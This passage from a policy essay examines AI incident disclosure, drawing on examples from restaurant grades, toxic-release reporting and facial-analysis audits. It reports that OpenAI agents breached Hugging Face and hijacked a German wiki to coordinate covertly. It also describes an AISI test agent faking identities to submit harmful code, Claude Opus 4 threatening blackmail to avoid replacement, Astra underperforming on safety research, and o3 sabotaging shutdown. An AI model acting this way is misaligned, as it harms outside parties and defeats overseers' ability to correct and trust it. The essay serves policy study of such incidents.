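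The agreement didn't cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how far the models had penetrated its systems, or how well the company had responded. The researchers also didn't examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but barely discussed "OpenAI's organizational failures". OpenAI admitted some of these failures in its own report, which the researchers hadn't seen before publication and didn't check.

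The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That is a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it meant the investigators could read what the model had done but not test under what conditions it would do it again.

OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and gave the researchers about 285 records of the models' actions and reasoning. After the researchers pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 records. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

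Most of the records were far too long for the three researchers to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the researchers didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version of the report contained more than 100 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. They say the report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

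Even with these limits, the investigation changed what the public knew. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. The earlier impression was that only one or two agents had been involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI had also corrected its account before then, adding that its models had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its upcoming Astra model had not been involved. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that such changes aren't a failure of reporting as long as the company dates them. Readers can then see what the company knew at each point.

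### The German wiki

OpenAI was much less open about an earlier incident. In May and June, its agents took over DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German website for programmers, and used it to exchange messages. The software developer Simon Willison dates the first posts to May 24. A human moderator began cleaning up on June 2, but the agents made about 13,000 more edits in the week from June 16. Their last edits came in early July.

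The public found out on September 4, when Reuters published the findings of independent researchers Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd. They had come across the wiki in late August while searching the internet for traces of unauthorized AI agents. *AI Agents Hijacked German Wiki to Cheat, OpenAI Delayed Disclosure* (Paganini, 2026) cites Reuters' report that OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

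OpenAI replied that the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that breach. It also said it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. The first point is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't publish a separate report. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to the company after the July breach to ask about similar cases. According to Fortune (2026), Ryan said the company refused to answer.

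Soon afterward, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told Reuters he had counted 18 other undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers looking for more. They can only find activity that leaves public traces, so their count is probably too low.

OpenAI filed an incident report on the wiki with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, although California's law hadn't required one. The filing suggests that the EU's wider definition matters in practice, although OpenAI may have filed only as a precaution. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report "without undue delay".

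Outside databases are a poor substitute for a company's own account. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents. One of its entries, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates the takeover to spring 2024. Another, *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), dates the start of the same events to May 2023. Someone counting incidents by year would get two wrong entries for one event.

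### The UK institute's report on itself

The UK's AI Security Institute responded very differently to an incident of its own that summer. On July 28, it noticed that agents in one of its hacking tests were acting against real people and organizations. It began investigating within an hour, according to Cyber Daily, and published its findings on August 4. Out-Law reports that the institute also stopped its tests.

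The institute had run the test 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in the most serious case, an agent invented false identities to get harmful code accepted into a public software project.

The institute also published a 35-page technical report that described its own part in the incident. The institute had switched off some of the models' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there. Other testers can check their own setups for the same problems.

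The comparison with OpenAI has limits. The institute doesn't sell models, so it had no customers to lose and no trade secrets in the model to protect, and its incident was much simpler to investigate. But it published an unflattering report in only a week, even though it depends on AI companies for access and on the public for its reputation.

### Alabama's subpoena and other official action

US officials used their general powers because the AI laws gave them so little authority. On August 3, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states were demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Their letter told the company to preserve its records of the breach, according to KQ2 (2026).

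Alabama, one of the 15, went further and announced a subpoena on August 24. The Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests under a consumer protection law. Several of them cover subjects that METR had agreed not to investigate:

- how OpenAI discovered the breach
- what safety measures it had in place for the test
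- every other case in which its models broke into a computer or account

If OpenAI answered the last request fully, Alabama would learn about any similar incidents, whether or not they met the definition in SB 53. OpenAI told CNN that it would share its technical report with the relevant authorities and publish its findings, which it did two days later. The report covered one breach, so it couldn't answer everything Alabama had asked. California's attorney general later issued a subpoena too.

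### How much to report

These cases are a good argument for a wider definition. The FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress, would cover loss of control of a model, unauthorized access to its weights and deception of its developer, even if nobody was harmed. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of anything unexpected that changes the public's or the government's understanding of the risks.

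Authorities might receive more reports than they could read. Agents misbehaved in about 8% of the UK institute's runs. At that rate, a company that ran a similar test 10,000 times would have about 820 cases to report. The EU unit responsible for enforcing the rules had only 36 people in August, according to The Next Web, so it could easily overlook an important case.

Companies could avoid much of this by grouping cases with the same cause, as the institute did when it published one report on all 10 runs. Arnold and Llerena also suggest that companies send a short notice at first, provide details later if officials ask for them, and report less urgent incidents periodically. METR has similarly proposed that companies log all such incidents but investigate only the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder.

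A broad definition of an incident with a short first notice seems better than a narrow definition with a long report. Officials can't follow up on incidents they don't know about, and a few unnecessary notices do little harm.

Reporting can also make honest companies look worse than secretive ones. OpenAI let METR investigate and then faced headlines about 700 attacking agents, which a company that kept a similar breach secret would have avoided. METR was aware of this problem, and Wijk and colleagues write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their wording and redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell what a less cautious draft would have contained.

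Mandatory reporting would reduce this problem, because a report would no longer single out the companies that volunteered. The rules can also state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as the European Commission does, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That protection shouldn't extend to the conduct being reported, or a company could escape responsibility for a reckless test just by reporting it.

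Employees need protection as well. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI for the identity of everyone there who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Investigators have good reason to ask, since these people may know what the company ignored. But employees who expect to be named in a government investigation may stop putting concerns in writing. Alabama could have asked for the complaints without names first, then requested the names of the few people it needed as witnesses.

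## Does disclosure change what companies do?

Legislators make AI companies publish documents partly in the hope that the companies will behave better. They had the same hope for earlier disclosure rules for restaurants, chemical plants and hospitals, which researchers have had time to study. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines 18 disclosure policies in the US and abroad. These policies often failed or backfired because the information was incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people who needed it.

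### The chain from report to response

Publishing information does nothing by itself. It has to start a chain of reactions, which Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) set out in *The Political Economy of Transparency*. In simplified form, the chain has four links:

1. A company publishes new information.
2. Someone notices and understands it.
3. That person can act on it, for example by buying from a competitor or complaining to a regulator.
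4. The company notices this reaction, or expects it, and changes its conduct.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four links holds 70% of the time, independently of the others. The whole chain then works only 24% of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup>), so a fairly good disclosure law can still achieve little. If three separate groups read the same report, the chance that at least one of them changes what the company does rises to about 50%.

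Disclosure can also lead a company to change in the wrong way, as nutrition labels did with some dieters. US law put the labels on food to reduce heart disease and cancer, but these dieters used them to pick cookies that were low in calories and high in saturated fat. Fung and colleagues would say that the labels had an effect on these shoppers but were not effective.

They rated eight US disclosure laws:

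| What companies or institutions disclose | Rating in 2004 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | Highly effective | Investors and analysts use the figures routinely |
| Restaurant hygiene grades | Highly effective | Customers see the grade at the door |
| Mortgage lending by race and area | Highly effective | Advocacy groups and regulators use the data to put pressure on banks |
| Nutrition facts | Moderately effective | Many shoppers ignore or misunderstand the labels |
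| Releases of toxic chemicals | Moderately effective | Regulators use the data, but home buyers and consumers mostly don't |
| Hazardous chemicals at work | Moderately effective | Workers struggle with the technical sheets |
| Hospital and surgeon report cards | Ineffective | Few patients know about them or have much choice |
| Planned plant closings | Ineffective | Workers have little time and few other jobs to go to |

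System cards most resemble the sheets on workplace chemicals, which are also technical documents that companies write about their own products. In the research that Fung and colleagues cite, workers understood only about 60% of the information in the sheets. But in one survey 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals, and manufacturers and their business customers found the sheets useful. System cards may work similarly, with most consumers ignoring them and a few large customers reading them closely.

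However, customers have less reason to act on AI risks than diners have to act on restaurant hygiene. Avoiding a dirty restaurant protects the diner's own health, while refusing to buy a model with dangerous hacking skills mostly protects other people. Choosing a different chatbot would not have protected Hugging Face from the attack by OpenAI's agents.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurant windows in 1998, and they became the standard example of disclosure that works. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie found that restaurants' inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to hygiene. They estimated that hospitalizations for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

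The Transparency Policy Project, whose directors wrote *Full Disclosure*, reports that 58% of restaurants had an A when the program began and 83% had one by 2003. Jin and Leslie found that revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C.

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have adopted restaurant grading since. But Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, show that the fall in illness probably had another cause. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. In its simplest form, the comparison is:

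Effect of grades = change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere

This comparison works only if illness would have changed by the same amount in both places without the grades. Ho and colleagues collected more than five times as much hospital data and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California a few years earlier. Its main source appears to have been a single egg ranch. Illness fell across the region as the outbreak ended.

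| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1997 | 1998 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County, which introduced grades | 20.0 | 16.1 | −20% |
| Orange County, which had no grades | 20.3 | 12.0 | −41% |

Ho and colleagues also applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which changed its grading policy at the time, and found an "effect" about as large as in Los Angeles. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and corrected the statistical model, the effect of the grades on illness disappeared.

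They did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers, so the grades may still have made restaurants cleaner, but some of the new A grades may have come from more generous inspectors. Ho had earlier found that inspectors in New York differed so much that the grades were unreliable.

Restaurant grading is only a loose guide to frontier AI. Government inspectors use the same checklist everywhere and reduce the result to one letter, which customers see when choosing among many restaurants. AI companies write their own reports, use different tests and have few competitors. The Los Angeles case is still a warning that a company can improve its published scores, and even win customers as a result, without measurably reducing harm.

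### Toxic chemicals by the pound

The Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel to frontier AI, because companies report on themselves, outsiders struggle to check the figures, and the harm falls mostly on people who aren't customers. Congress created it in 1986, after a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India. It requires manufacturers to report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, but doesn't limit the amount.

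Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the US Environmental Protection Agency called the program one of the country's most cost-effective tools. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) checked this claim for oil refineries by linking their reports to census data on their production and pollution control spending.

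The refineries had become much cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. But their toxic releases fell when they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollution, which conventional regulation already limited. Refineries were also cleaner in states with their own goals for reducing toxic releases. Bui concludes that disclosure may have helped, most likely because state and local governments used the data, but that people had given it some of the credit that belonged to conventional regulation.

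Investors may have put some pressure on companies too. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most on the day the data came out later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. But Bui points out that in studies of this kind, all the companies' data came out on the same day, so any other news that day could have moved many share prices together. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant reaction to the data for oil companies. Investors in other industries may have behaved differently.

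Companies also responded to how people measured pollution. Journalists ranked the "worst polluters" by total pounds, which treats a pound of a mild irritant like a pound of a carcinogen. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that large firms reduced their overall emissions but did not significantly reduce the particularly harmful ones. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found that when states spread the raw data more widely, companies released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the health risk hardly changed.

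If readers judged AI companies by the number of safety tests they publish, a company could add 20 easy tests and skip the one most likely to embarrass it.

Reporting thresholds also let companies shift harmful activity to operations they don't have to report. The Niskanen Center describes a study of US greenhouse gas reporting, which applies only to plants that emit more than 25,000 tons. It found that companies with plants on both sides of the threshold lowered emission rates at plants that had to report and raised them at those that didn't. An AI developer could likewise do its riskiest work on models just below a law's computing threshold, or keep a dangerous model for internal use.

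### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Its Local Law 144 applies to software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results, and notify job candidates (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

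The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each racial group and sex:

Impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

If the software selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US officials and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. Its drafters expected job seekers to avoid biased employers, who would then look for fairer software.

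*Null Compliance* (2024) examined compliance with the law a few months after it took effect. Acting as job seekers, 155 students spent up to half an hour per company searching for audit reports and notices to candidates. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among 391 employers.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies, so the low count doesn't prove that they broke it. One test is whether they give the software's score more weight than any other factor. The law applies, for example, if an employer gives the score a weight of 40%, and an interview and work experience 30% each. If the employer changes the weights to 33% for the score and 34% for the interview, the law may no longer apply, even though the software is the same.

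An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such software, or has decided that its software doesn't count. The study calls this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

The published results were also suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors in a companion study had said that much, perhaps most, of the software on the market would fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. This can be rational, because the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year by the study's calculation, while a bad audit result could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination lawsuit.

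Even the published reports didn't help job seekers much. The students found them hard to find and hard to tell apart from other legal notices, and none explained the numbers well enough to guide a decision. One employer did stop using the software, but only for jobs in New York City.

New York City's enforcement didn't make up for these problems. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics* reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies it examined, while the New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same group.

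Frontier AI laws have some of the same weaknesses, since developers usually keep their computing power secret and are the first to decide whether an update is large enough to require a new report. But frontier developers are few and well known, so a missing system card attracts more attention than a missing notice from one of hundreds of employers. New York's experience may therefore be a better guide to what would happen if legislators extended these laws to thousands of smaller companies.

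### Companies named in a facial-analysis audit

Disclosure by outsiders has worked better in at least one case. In early 2018, the study Gender Shades reported how accurately programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii classified faces as male or female. All three made more errors on women than on men, especially on women with darker skin. The researchers had sent the companies their findings in December 2017, before publishing them with the companies' names.

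Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the difference in error rates between the groups on which each program did worst and best:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
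| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Unknown | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Unknown | 22.5 |

IBM released a new version about two months after it received the findings, and the other two companies did so after about six months. Disclosure seems to have worked at every step. The results were easy to understand, newspapers covered them, customers could choose another supplier, and each company knew that its competitors were under the same pressure.

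The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks because nobody had tested those two companies in 2017, so they may have improved too. The companies that were tested that year may also have fixed only the problem that made headlines. In 2019, a US government study of 189 facial recognition programs found that many were still far more likely to confuse two different people if they were Black or Asian than if they were white.

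It mattered that outsiders repeated the test, because IBM's own version gave a much lower error rate for darker-skinned women. IBM reported 3.5%, counting only the cases in which its program was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

This audit resembles tests of frontier models in that a few companies compete, outsiders can query their products over the internet, and developers can release a new version within months. But better accuracy for darker-skinned women also made the audited products easier to sell, whereas making a frontier model refuse dangerous requests can annoy customers. Also, nobody knows how to fix some faults in frontier models, such as deception, just by adding more data. Public rankings of AI companies' transparency have had less consistent results than this audit.

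### Seeing a system without understanding it

Some critics doubt that disclosure can do what its supporters expect, even when companies comply. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people too easily assume that seeing inside a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. A company can hide an important fact among thousands of unimportant ones. A system may change before anyone finishes studying it. Readers who discover wrongdoing but have no power to stop it may only become cynical.

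This criticism applies strongly to frontier AI because developers don't fully understand their own models. OpenAI published a long system card for GPT-6 Astra but still took two months to report that the model was quietly doing worse work on some safety research.

A report can be useful to people who don't understand it if someone they trust does. Small investors rarely read company accounts, but analysts do, and the share price reflects what they find. Organizations like METR could similarly interpret AI companies' reports for the public. But these experts can only explain facts that someone already knows.

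Ananny and Crawford argue for examining the whole system, including the institutions and people around the algorithm. That is often easier than understanding a model's weights. A reader can ask who approved a release, which warnings they had seen and whether anyone objected, and the company knows the answers. System cards currently include very little of this information.

### Disclosure in place of limits

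Another objection is that disclosure gives politicians an easy way to look active while avoiding real limits. New York City's hiring law is a good example, since an employer can publish proof of severe bias and still comply. The refinery data also suggest that binding rules caused much of the change credited to disclosure.

Disclosure may also lead to limits on companies. Mortgage lending data showed the wider public that banks were discriminating, which helped bring about stricter rules. Another law then made the data more powerful. Under that law, regulators consider a bank's lending record before they approve a merger, so a bank that ignored its critics could lose a deal.

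Disclosure is the wrong tool for some dangers. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) gives the example of mercury in food, which it says governments should ban rather than rely on every shopper to read a label. It also advises governments to look for another approach when there is no agreed way to measure a risk, when the risk is hard to explain, or when no agency can oversee the disclosure system. Frontier AI has all of these problems to some degree. But poor measurement would also make binding limits harder to write, so it isn't a reason to prefer them over disclosure.

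Disclosure laws can also weaken over time. *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?* (2009), a chapter from the online edition of *Full Disclosure*, explains that legislators often pass them in a crisis and then lose interest. The burden falls on a few companies that can organize and lobby, while the benefits are spread across a large public that mostly isn't paying attention. The laws tend to improve only if organized groups use the information or some of the companies come to support disclosure.

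Food companies came to support federal nutrition labels partly to avoid different rules in every state. AI companies have a similar reason to support a federal law. OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 was also promising, though the company made it soon after the Hugging Face breach, when opposing all new rules would have been unpopular.

### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

Published information reaches competitors and criminals as well as the public. Bui notes that even data on a factory's toxic releases might let competitors infer its costs and efficiency. A detailed account of how a company trained a model would be far more valuable to them, and a detailed account of a successful biological weapons test could help someone repeat it.

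Companies can avoid much of this danger by publishing results without methods. A company can warn the public that its model gives experts meaningful help with a biological weapon without explaining how to build one. Publishing even the bare result carries some risk, because thieves learn which model is worth stealing and competitors learn what is possible. But competitors usually find out what a model can do soon after its release, and keeping the result secret would leave the people who could be harmed unable to prepare.

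Publishing results without the methods makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the results are right. Companies could give the methods to a regulator or auditor under confidentiality rules, but the public would then have to trust whoever reviews them. Disputes over redaction also show how hard it is to agree on what must stay secret.

### The burden on smaller companies

Writing a report takes about as much work in a small company as in a large one. If a system card takes four people a month, a startup with 20 employees uses 20% of its staff for that month, while a company with 4,000 uses 0.1%. Large developers could therefore support heavy disclosure rules partly because the rules hurt new competitors.

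Legislators have mostly answered this objection by exempting smaller companies from the demanding duties, as California did for developers with revenue of $500 million or less. Smaller companies can also improve. Doshi and colleagues found that smaller facilities reduced their toxic emissions faster than larger ones after they had to report them.

The exemption for small companies has a drawback, because a model's danger depends on what it can do, not on its developer's revenue. A small company could publicly release a dangerous model's weights and have to disclose only a few basic facts. One way to reduce this problem is to base a few important duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, on the model rather than the company's size, and require the longer paperwork only from large companies.

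### Bad headlines for the candid company

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card that described a test in which the model had access to a fictional company's email. The messages showed that a newer system would soon replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. When testers prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences, it often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer let it keep running.

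Many headlines left out that Anthropic had designed the scenario to make the model choose between accepting its replacement and manipulating someone. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, reports that people on social media called the results "scary" and said they would make users distrust the model and the company. Goldman praises Anthropic's openness but fears that other companies will now hide similar behavior to avoid the same treatment.

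Anthropic and OpenAI have since continued to publish embarrassing findings about their own models, including Mythos Preview's misbehavior and Astra's poor work on safety research, so bad headlines haven't stopped these disclosures. This is only partly reassuring, because outsiders can't tell how many findings companies have kept secret.

A law that requires every developer to report would spread the bad publicity more evenly. But a developer could still avoid having bad news to report by not looking for it, for example by never running a blackmail test. The auditors in New York described companies deciding, after learning the result, that they were better off staying silent.

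A better solution, suggested by the facial-analysis audit, is for an outside group to run the same test on every major model and publish all the results together, with a plain explanation of the setup. Readers could then see whether one company's model was unusually bad or the whole industry had the same fault. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, did part of this work in 2025 when it reported that OpenAI's o3 had sabotaged a mechanism for shutting the model down. Without such tests, the public might have thought only Anthropic had this kind of problem.

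### Starting with a reader and a decision

Many disclosures fail because their writers had no particular reader in mind. Allison-Hope and Wallace (*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, 2026) argue that a company should first decide who will read a report and what decision it should help them make. They mention investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers, who need different things. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted its own disclosure recommendations, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so both have an interest in this kind of reporting.

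Applied to a new model, their advice might lead to something like this:

| Reader | Decision | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital buying an AI agent | Whether to let it read patient records | How often attacks succeed with the hospital's own settings |
| A software company's security team | Which flaws to fix first | What kinds of flaws the model can exploit, before its release |
| A regulator | Whether to investigate | A list of incidents and of changes to the company's promises |
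| A safety researcher | What to test next | Test methods and sample transcripts |

A single 200-page system card could contain all of this, but the hospital would probably never find the part it needs. The security team would get its information too late, because the card comes out on release day. Allison-Hope and Wallace also want companies to use the same methods and categories each year, so that readers can track changes and compare companies.

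Tailoring a disclosure to one audience can fail if the writer picks the wrong one. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory for communities near factories, but regulators made the most use of it. Some banks used mortgage disclosure data to find new customers in neglected neighborhoods. No one designing those laws could have predicted everyone who would find the data useful, so companies should publish the underlying data as well as the short versions. Some places do this with restaurant inspections, publishing a letter grade for customers in a hurry and the full report for anyone who wants more detail.

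### Which tools can keep up with releases

Governments have other ways to influence companies. They can require a license before a release, make companies pay for the harm they cause, or set safety standards that every model must meet. Each runs on a different timetable:

| Tool | What a company must do before release | When outsiders can force a change |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a report | After someone reads it and reacts |
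| Licensing of each model | Get the government's approval | Before release |
| Liability | Nothing | After harm, usually through a lawsuit |
| Safety standards | Meet the standard | When someone checks, which may be later |

#### Licensing

Licensing offers the strongest protection before release. It delays each model, as critics who call it too slow often point out, but it can leave the number of releases unchanged if the agency has enough reviewers to handle several models at once. If a company finishes a model every three weeks and each review takes 60 days, the agency would have about three of the company's models under review at any time. Each model would come out 60 days late, but the company could still release one every three weeks.

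The delay is more harmful when an update fixes a fault. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but a 60-day review of the replacement would have left users with the bad version for two months. A sensible licensing law would let companies return to an approved version or strengthen a safeguard without waiting for review.

A government could also license the developer, as it licenses banks and airlines, and let the company release models freely as long as it keeps its license. This could handle any number of releases, but it would give up the main advantage of licensing each model, since a careful company can still release a dangerous model.

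#### Liability

Liability applies to every version from the moment of release, and no agency has to examine the model first. Its usefulness depends on whether companies expect to pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage. The expected cost is $100 million, so a company that had to pay for all of it would spend up to that amount to remove the risk. If the company has only $2 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $20 million and it would spend far too little on safety.

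Courts are also slow. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face breach, which is fast for such a case, but OpenAI had already released a new generation of models. A judgment may take years. Victims also have to show what caused the harm, and they often need the company's own records to do it. Disclosure can help them, but New York City's hiring law shows that the threat of lawsuits also gives companies a reason not to publish.

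#### Safety standards

Standards can apply to a new model on its first day, because the company knows the rule in advance and can check its own compliance. If a standard forbids staff to use a model widely before a hacking test, the company also knows exactly what to do, whereas under a disclosure law it has to guess how readers will react to what it discloses.

Good standards take a long time to write, and a standard that depends on one test can become obsolete within a few model generations. Rules about procedure last longer, but a company can follow a procedure badly. Someone also has to check compliance, and with so many releases, most checks would happen after release.

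#### Disclosure

Disclosure is the easiest tool to use at the speed of releases, since a company can publish a system card on the same day as the model. Reacting to it takes longer, because the documents are long and a customer who has built a product around a model may need months to switch.

Disclosure can still quickly change what companies do if they expect a reaction. Some manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures, and food companies introduced healthier products before nutrition labels became mandatory. An AI company that knows it must publish a result may likewise fix a fault before release. But it has to know in advance what it must publish, and believe that someone will read it and act on it.

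Disclosure isn't enough to prevent harm that nobody can undo, such as the spread of a dangerous model's weights after a developer publishes them. Licensing is the only one of these tools that lets an outsider stop such a release beforehand, and it might be manageable if governments required it only for the most capable models with downloadable weights.
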